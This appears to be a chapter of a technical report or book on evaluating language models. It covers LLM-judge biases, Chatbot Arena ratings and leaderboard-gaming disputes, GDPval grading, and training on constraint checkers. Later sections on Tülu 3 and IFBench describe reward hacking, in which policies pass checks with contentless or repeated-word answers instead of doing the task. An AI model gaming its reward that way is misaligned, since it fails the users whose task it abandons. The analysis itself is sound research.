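Keeping the test prompts secret would not have helped, because the researchers developed the text without using them. Length control raised the null model's win rate, which was 76.9% before the correction, because the text was short. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and current judges may well resist this particular text. But a high win rate still isn't proof that a model answered the questions, and reading a handful of the responses would have shown that the null model had not.

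### Current judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clearest improvement was on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. *JudgeBench* (2024) reported 56.57% for a judge based on GPT-4o. In the 2026 tests, which used a different judging prompt, GPT-4o scored 66.7%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%.

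There was no such progress on MT-Bench. The 21 judges agreed with human raters in 79% to 85% of comparisons without ties, no better than GPT-4 in 2023. The judges may still have improved, because human raters disagree with one another so often on these questions that even a better judge would not agree with them much more often.

Norman and colleagues argue that such percentages exaggerate reliability, because two raters sometimes agree by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

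$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Chance cannot explain a drop of that size. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, and with that value 84.9% gives a kappa of 0.77. The more likely explanation is that the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.511 would then correspond to about 67% raw agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% with ties in 2023. So much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about when two answers are equally good.

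Position bias has almost disappeared in some judges but not in others. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and found that the share of wins for the first position departed from 50% by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, nearly always giving the same verdict when given the same pair again. This was partly because it kept favouring the same position, so a repeat test can't replace a test with the order swapped.

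The evidence on verbosity bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and they conclude that the bias has become much smaller. They warn that they used only one judging prompt. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning for several models, which could affect any of their results. A correlation is also a weaker test than padding an answer without changing its content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) ran that kind of test on judges that can also process images and found them even more vulnerable to verbosity than to position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differed between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

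Other biases persist. *Judging the Judges* measured a style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76 before any correction, which can favour models that use a lot of markdown. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores. The AlpacaEval data may show the same self-preference. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with Claude 3 Opus, Claude's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 40.4% to 43.3%, while those of the three other models fell. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so self-preference was smaller than the differences between them.

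### Whether judges notice broken constraints

An LLM judge usually detects a broken hard constraint when asked about that constraint alone. It misses many violations when it checks a list of constraints, and tends to do even worse when it compares whole answers.

*IF-RewardBench* tested judges with a list of constraints for each prompt. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had an F1 score of 0.909 on satisfied constraints but only 0.681 on violated ones. F1 on violations is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.496 on violations and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.335. People scored 0.744, so some of these cases were hard for people too.

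Most judges tested both ways did worse without the list, when they had to compare whole responses as AlpacaEval's judge does. The correlation between GLM-4.6's ranking of responses and the correct ranking fell from 0.422 to 0.270, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 0.572 to 0.513. Specialised reward models, which were tested only on whole responses, scored at most 0.133. This is worrying for RLHF, because a policy can't learn to keep to a word limit from a reward model that doesn't detect violations.

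High accuracy can hide this weakness. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 653 constraints that people labeled as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. Since 555 were satisfied, a judge that approved everything would have been right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell below 85%. These judges found some violations, but they also rejected constraints that the responses had satisfied. They did worst on partly satisfied constraints, which they often marked as fully satisfied. Over five runs with random variation, GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of the constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning did so on 5.2%.

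Model judges do better when the question is narrower. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested them on single constraints, using model-written answers that satisfied or violated the constraint, and concluded that models could judge adherence reliably. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with program checkers on all 300 sampled verdicts. An audit in the same study found mistakes in the checkers. When one constraint banned digits and another required a numbered list, models sensibly wrote the numbers as words, but the list checker did not recognize them.

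Judges can also be stricter than programs. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) compared the two on numeric limits, such as budgets and durations. The program flagged 0.5% of cases, while the judge marked 3.9% as stretched or violated. Some of that gap may come from the "stretched" category, which a judge can apply to a proposal that stays within its limit.

AlpacaEval's judge receives no list of constraints and only has to choose the better answer. In the photosynthesis example, it might well prefer the non-compliant four-bullet answer for its extra detail.

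## Chatbot Arena, GDPval and grading by human comparison

On Chatbot Arena, the person who wrote the prompt chooses the better answer. That person knows whether a fourth bullet about photosynthesis is welcome or will break the form it must fit. AlpacaEval's judge does not have this information. LMSYS, a research group that grew out of the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, it moved to its own domain as LMArena in September 2024 and became a company in April 2025. It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026 and now reports more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

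### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, calling a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, so that the names can't influence the choice. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the first nine months. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes came after a single exchange.

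A plain win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that also links a reward model's scores to preferences, but with one rating per model instead of one score per response. Chiang and colleagues choose the ratings whose predictions fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. The leaderboard puts these ratings on the scale that chess players use, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

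$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, this gives 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) = 1/1.562, or 64%.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 17 | 52.4% |
| 38 | 55.4% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The ratings also predict results for pairs of models that were never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can sum up a model's strength, which is only roughly true if A is better at code and C is better at poetry. A model's rating therefore depends on the mix of prompts that visitors submit.

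Each rating has a margin of error. In the ranking that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model ranks below another only if its whole confidence interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. To narrow the intervals, the researchers show visitors the pairs of models whose votes should reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on past votes, estimating the win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this method and 6,800 with random pairing.

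Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any of the predictions, so you can't tell from a rating whether either answer was good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena to study how people's standards rise over time. If standards rose equally for all models, voters might press "both are bad" more often, but the ratings would not change.

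### What voters overlook

A vote records which of two answers someone preferred soon after reading them. To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote which. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from either GPT-3.5 or the small open model Llama-2-13B. The students looked up factual claims and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

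Voters agreed with an individual student between 73% and 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama pairs and 79% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap is clear only for the Llama pairs. On the GPT-3.5 pairs, one student agreed with the voters more often than with the other student.

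The overlooked errors seem to have helped the weaker model. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 250 points on the leaderboard's scale. The two students preferred it in 87% and 89%, which correspond to gaps of about 330 and 370 points. The comparisons were also easy because the models were so unequal. Voters probably agree with careful judges less often when comparing two leading models, just as GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench matched human verdicts less often when the models were close in quality.

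Many prompts can't separate good models from mediocre ones. Chiang and colleagues sampled 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations. Chiang and colleagues also expected Chatbot Arena's voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those people ask at work.

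Visitors also vote before they use the answer. Someone who asks for a tiramisu recipe votes before making it, and someone who asks for a contract clause votes before anyone disputes the contract. Arena can collect a huge number of first impressions, but visitors have usually left before the consequences appear.

### Style control

In 2024 some of the rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether length and formatting explained this. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The formula becomes

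$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where $z_k$ measures how far the two answers differ in feature *k*, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly that feature affects votes. The new ratings $\beta$ estimate how often people would choose each model if both answers were equally long and had the same formatting. AlpacaEval's designers had corrected their judge's preference for length in a similar way.

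For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. An answer three times as long as its rival has *z* = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If the length coefficient were 0.5 (an invented value), the length term would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would raise an even chance of winning to 56%, the equivalent of about 43 rating points.

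Length had a much larger effect than the markdown features. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and the Llama model came third. These changes could affect which model a company chooses from the leaderboard.

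The correction has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's, because longer answers may also be better ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials to separate length from quality. Formatting can also be useful in itself, as when headings help a reader find one setting in a long manual. A style-controlled rating therefore isn't necessarily a better measure of usefulness than an ordinary one. A large gap between the two ratings still suggests that much of a model's position is due to how its answers look.

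Answers can please voters in other ways too. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, noticed that recent models had become more expressive and extended the method to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. They repeat the warning that a positive tone may accompany better content. Each correction covers only the features that someone has thought to measure.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

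In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, one of which, Maverick, beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena. But according to Wikipedia, Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one it released to the public. The votes may have measured the experimental version's appeal correctly, but they were a poor guide to the public model. LMArena changed its policies in response.

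The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that developers had also been testing many unreleased versions on the site. The paper combined data on two million comparisons and 243 models. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the first three months of 2025, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's leaderboard for image tasks included. A developer could publish its favourite variant and leave the other scores undisclosed.

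This biases ratings even if the variants are equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the highest of several scores tends to be one with good luck. If $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ are the estimated ratings of *N* equally good variants, then

$$E\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > E\big[\hat\beta_k\big] \quad \text{for } N \geq 2.$$

The size of the bias is much less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues set that difference arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

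Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so chance would readily produce a 17-point difference. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which would raise its predicted win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 53%. This 20-point gain is closer to LMArena's estimate than to the simulated gain of 100 points.

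Choosing among variants that really differ is a more serious problem. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably wasn't all luck, and new votes would not remove the part that came from a real difference between the versions. LMArena sees choosing among variants as a benefit because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

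Testing several versions and choosing the one voters prefer benefits everyone if voters preferred it for its accuracy. But if they preferred it because its answers were longer and friendlier, the developer has selected for first impressions, and testing 27 versions allows much stronger selection than testing two. Goodhart's law then applies even without any training on the votes. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but they would not correct for selection for style.

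Developers can also train on the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from Reka, a small company, took part in at most 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This practice may be reasonable for a free chat service, but it gives the largest developers the most information about the test.

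To estimate the value of this information, Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different proportions of Arena data. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that an LLM judge grades ArenaHard, rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues partly answer this by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn the style of the test, but weaker evidence of how many human votes it would gain.

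Both sides had something to gain from the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena's business depends on trust in its rankings, and it has sold evaluations to model developers since September 2025. LMArena denies that anyone received special treatment. It says it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and let any developer take part, including Cohere, which tested nine models in early 2025.

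### GDPval and professional graders

In GDPval, professionals compare finished work instead of casting quick votes as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations. The main results come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI published.

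Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and identified the occupations in them with the highest total wages. They kept those in which GPT-4o judged at least 60% of the work to be digital, based on official task descriptions. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times.

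A GDPval task is very different from a typical Arena prompt. Tangermann's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace* lists examples that include an analysis of competitors in parcel delivery, an assessment of images of skin lesions and a sales brochure for a property. About two thirds of the tasks come with reference files, and the result may be a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a video. An average task in the gold subset takes an expert about seven hours.

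To grade a response, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks the model's work against a human expert's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

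Two professionals who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so someone who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The 71% is lower than the 79% to 90% agreement between the Berkeley students, but it doesn't show that professionals are worse judges. The students compared very unequal models, and GDPval's graders also agreed more often about weaker models. Two accountants may also have good reasons to prefer different versions of a report.

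### What the first results showed

Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Tangermann reports just over 40% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 13.7% for GPT-4o, which was then more than a year old. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error on these figures could be as large as six or seven points. The improvement since GPT-4o was real, but Claude Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 was less certain.

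Patwardhan and colleagues also categorized the graders' written reasons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, for example by ignoring reference data or using the wrong file format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. So constraints matter to professionals too, and they notice many violations that a word counter couldn't detect. Appearance also matters to them. Claude did especially well on layout, and a prompt that made GPT-5 inspect its documents for visual faults raised its win rate by five points. Some of those faults were serious, such as black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

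A win rate counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as the same loss. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had other experts review the GPT-5 work that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of the work was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better than the human expert's. Most of the remaining work was usable but weaker than the human version.

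To find out what a win rate means for someone who uses the model at work, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time needed to try the model once, review the result, and do the task by hand if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time an expert needs and *w* the win rate, the expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H.$$

*H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% in this calculation and ran for about four and a half minutes, so *T* is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

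| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o produced its work 327 times as fast as an expert but would have slowed its user down overall. A model saves time only when *wH* exceeds *M* + *R*, which requires a win rate of about 27%. The formula is harsh in assuming that a rejected draft saves no work, but lenient in leaving out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

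### Results in 2026

Scores rose quickly after that. In April 2026, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these are again shares of wins and ties, the leading models went from slightly below the human experts to well above them in seven months. But Mint's table doesn't identify the graders, and professionals and an automatic grader could give different results, so these scores may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

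Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports its results on the GDPval tasks as ratings instead of percentages. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890. OpenAI has moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the previous one on GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat an internal test, so this figure deserves less weight than the 2025 results on published tasks.

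The original GDPval leaves out much of a professional's work. Its prompts contain the full context of each task, whereas a new employee often has to find out what the client wants and where the data are. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a harder test called GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. One of its finance tasks involves about 2,000 files on a company takeover. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GDPx tasks are also longer and harder, so missing context only partly explains the low scores.

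### The price of expertise

Professional grading is expensive. Three attempts at each of 220 tasks, with three graders per attempt, make 1,980 comparisons for one model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a working year. At the median wage of about $47 an hour implied by their figures, this would cost more than $90,000 per model, and they note that experts this experienced would probably charge more. Arena's voters receive access to the models instead of pay, and most spend far less time on each judgment.

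OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. It was less reliable when grading OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because it gave higher grades to answers like its own. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. Experts can also save time by writing criteria that a model can apply to any number of responses, as physicians did for OpenAI's HealthBench.

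Training needs far more scores than evaluation does. One pass through the training data that Yoon and colleagues used involves roughly 760,000 scores. At an hour per score, a professional would need about 365 working years to produce them. A constraint checker can do it in minutes, which makes it tempting to train on the checks even though they cover so little of what GDPval's graders look for.

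## IFBench and training on the checker

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used constraint checkers as a training reward, and in some of their runs the model learned to pass the checks with empty text. They created 14,973 prompts by adding constraints of IFEval's 25 types to requests from an older training set. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had been trained on example answers and then, using direct preference optimization (DPO), on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the new training, a response that passed its check earned a reward of 10.

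### Over-optimisation in Tülu 3

β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base policy, and a low β lets the policy change more to increase its reward. Lambert and colleagues found that larger changes usually came with lower average scores across their benchmarks. With β at 0.01, the policy's responses to the constraint prompts had no meaningful content.

They contrast these with responses from a run with β at 0.1, which they consider free of the problem. Several prompts asked for the length of a pen. One also required the word "craspedodromous" 25 times. The model declined to repeat it, for the sake of brevity, and discussed how to measure a pen, which is sensible but fails the check. Another required five paragraphs separated by dividers, and the model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five, without mentioning a pen. The stronger penalty made empty answers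 less common but didn't eliminate them.

The released model shows little sign of damage because Lambert and colleagues tested the model regularly during training and kept an early version. This last stage of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 82.4% and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5% to 34.5%. Some runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but did worse on other benchmarks.

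Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the programs' pass-or-fail results, and they advise against it because the results became noisier. But they tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the program compares the final number with the known answer. The reward model has little to add there, because a response that passes has already done most of what the user wanted. It may have more to add when the program only checks for five paragraphs, since a response can pass that check without answering the question.

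### IFBench

The same project produced early evidence that models learn IFEval's constraint types without becoming better at constraints in general. Lambert and colleagues wrote a second test with 52 new constraint types. Tülu 3 8B scored 24.3% on it, compared with 82.4% on IFEval, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.5%, compared with 88.0%. The new constraints may have been harder, so these gaps don't prove much. A better test was to leave the synthetic examples out of the first stage of training. These examples included many prompts with IFEval's constraints. Without them, the IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, but the score on the new constraints hardly changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%.

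Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, then built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. They asked language model users which constraints they had tried, wrote others themselves, and kept those that a short Python program could check. They attached most of the constraints to unpublished prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had people check that each constraint suited its prompt.

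| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!) |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | Copy the words between two given positions |
| Custom | Generate seven rows of comma-separated data under given column names |

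In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although models with as few as two billion parameters had passed 80% on IFEval. (By May 2026 the best score listed by Ai2, the institute behind Tülu 3 and IFBench, was 82.9%.) Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. They are probably right, given the experiment with the synthetic examples, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. One of them allows only words of two, three, five, seven or eleven letters, which most people would struggle to keep up for a paragraph, so some of the gap must come from difficulty.

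IFBench's realism is also mixed. Ai2 quotes Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, who finds it closer to real-world use than earlier tests of instruction following. That seems right for the requests, which real users typed, and for a few constraints, such as the one about comma-separated data, but less so for the one about prime word lengths. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived" and name the restriction to checkable constraints as a limitation.

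### IFTrain and the reward for several constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. They intended IFTrain to teach basic skills such as counting and copying. They also intended it to be separate from IFBench, so that IFBench could test whether the skills transferred.

Some of IFBench's test constraints closely resemble training constraints in IFTrain. Both sets include a constraint to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain has a constraint to copy the text between two character positions, and IFBench has one to copy the text between two word positions. IFTrain requires one palindrome, and IFBench requires ten. Most of the 58 test constraints don't resemble a training constraint this closely, but a gain on IFBench partly reflects practice on very similar tasks.

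A program built each training prompt by taking a request from Tülu 3's training data and adding between one and six constraints. It consulted a list of conflicts so as not to combine constraints that contradict each other. The reward for a response is a sum over its *n* constraints:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the checker's verdict on constraint *i*, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that let developers make some constraints count for more. Unlike the all-or-nothing verdict *V*, this reward gives credit for partial compliance. The photosynthesis prompt asks for three bullets with the word "light" twice. If each verdict is 1 or 0 and the multipliers and weights are all 1, the good answer and the empty one both earn 2, the good answer with four bullets earns 1, and a paragraph that meets neither constraint earns 0. GRPO's adjusted scores are then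 +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training now discourages the four-bullet answer less than the paragraph, but it still encourages the empty answer exactly as much as the good one.

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. The policy did worse when the constraints used different numerical ranges in training and testing, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing, than when the ranges overlapped. Training on a range wider than the test range worked as well as training on an identical one, and often better.

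They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. For DPO, they collected answers from five models and paired an answer that met every constraint with one that didn't. The models met all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and these were mostly the easy ones, as 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO doesn't need a correct answer in advance, since the checker can grade whatever the policy writes. Starting from the Tülu 3 DPO model, GRPO reached 89.65% on IFEval and further DPO reached 79.67%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of four prompts, so the advantage of GRPO on unfamiliar constraints is unproven.

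Policies that started from a pretrained model not yet trained to answer users did better on IFBench. The policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1%, and the one trained from the Tülu model built on it reached 44.6%. It isn't clear why, because the pretrained models also used a prompt format that made them reason before answering. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

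### The fall in AlpacaEval

The table shows how this training affected the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model on six tests. Only AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, estimates how good an open-ended answer is.

| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
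| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The gains on constraints were large. The pass rate on IFBench's word-level constraints, such as the one about prime lengths, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Counting constraints improved least, from 45.3% to 53.1%.

The paper's headline figures, a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, differ slightly from those in the table above. The starting values are for the finished Tülu 3 model, which had already had some training on checkers, whereas the new training began from the DPO model. The 45.9 may be a mistake, since it matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not the Tülu result in any of the paper's tables. The table above gives a better comparison because it shows the same model before and after training.

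The paper also reports a Qwen2.5-7B model that scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K after IF-RLVR. This result isn't comparable with the Tülu result, because the Qwen model was a pretrained model with no training in answering users' requests, and Pyatkin and colleagues give no earlier score for it. Its low scores may simply show that constraint training is no substitute for the usual training of a chat model.

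Pyatkin and colleagues write that IF-RLVR "slightly harms" other evaluations, such as AlpacaEval 2. "Slightly" is fair for MMLU, but the Tülu model's AlpacaEval win rate fell 12 points from 33.5, a loss of more than a third. With 805 prompts, that drop is far too large to be chance. Shorter answers probably don't explain it either, because Lambert and colleagues report the same 33.5 as a length-controlled win rate, and the later score presumably has the same correction.

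The unavoidable loss of quality from following a constraint also can't explain much of this drop, because most AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary requests that leave the model free to write the best answer it can. The policy had become worse at answering these requests, but its scores on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning stayed nearly the same, so it seems to have kept its abilities and changed how it wrote.

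IFTrain itself may have contributed to the loss. Three of its 29 constraint types tell the model to copy the request instead of answering it. Training on them rewards a policy for ignoring the user's question, which is correct for those prompts but bad as a general behavior. Nobody has tested whether removing these types would reduce the loss.

### What the judge preferred

To examine the trade-off directly, Pyatkin and colleagues compared the model's responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts before and after training. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 10 against the prompt with its constraint removed. On both benchmarks, it gave the base policy higher scores on average, while the checkers passed the trained policy more often.

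This fits the fall in AlpacaEval, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss was avoidable. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. The base policy ignores the rule and writes a normal summary, while the trained policy follows it and writes a strained one. A judge that isn't given the rule will prefer the normal summary, even if the strained one is the best possible under the rule. A fairer comparison would use only prompts on which both policies complied. The judge's instructions were also confusing, since they still listed "how well it conforms to the constraints" as a consideration even though the constraints were no longer in the prompt.

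Pyatkin and colleagues checked the benchmark by hand to remove prompts where a model could do the task or satisfy the constraint, but not both. For the much larger training set of about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, the only safeguard they describe is the list of constraints that contradict each other. Prompts with a constraint that ruined the task could therefore have stayed in the training set, and on those prompts the checker would reward the policy for abandoning the task.

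The paper's clearest example of over-optimisation involves no such conflict. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells more pots when it lowers the price, and asks for the price cut that would bring the highest daily profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model responded with the five required words in bold, repeated over and over. The problem needs only a few lines of algebra, and a writer could solve it, pad the explanation and fit in the required words. The result would be long-winded but correct, so almost all of the loss in usefulness was avoidable.

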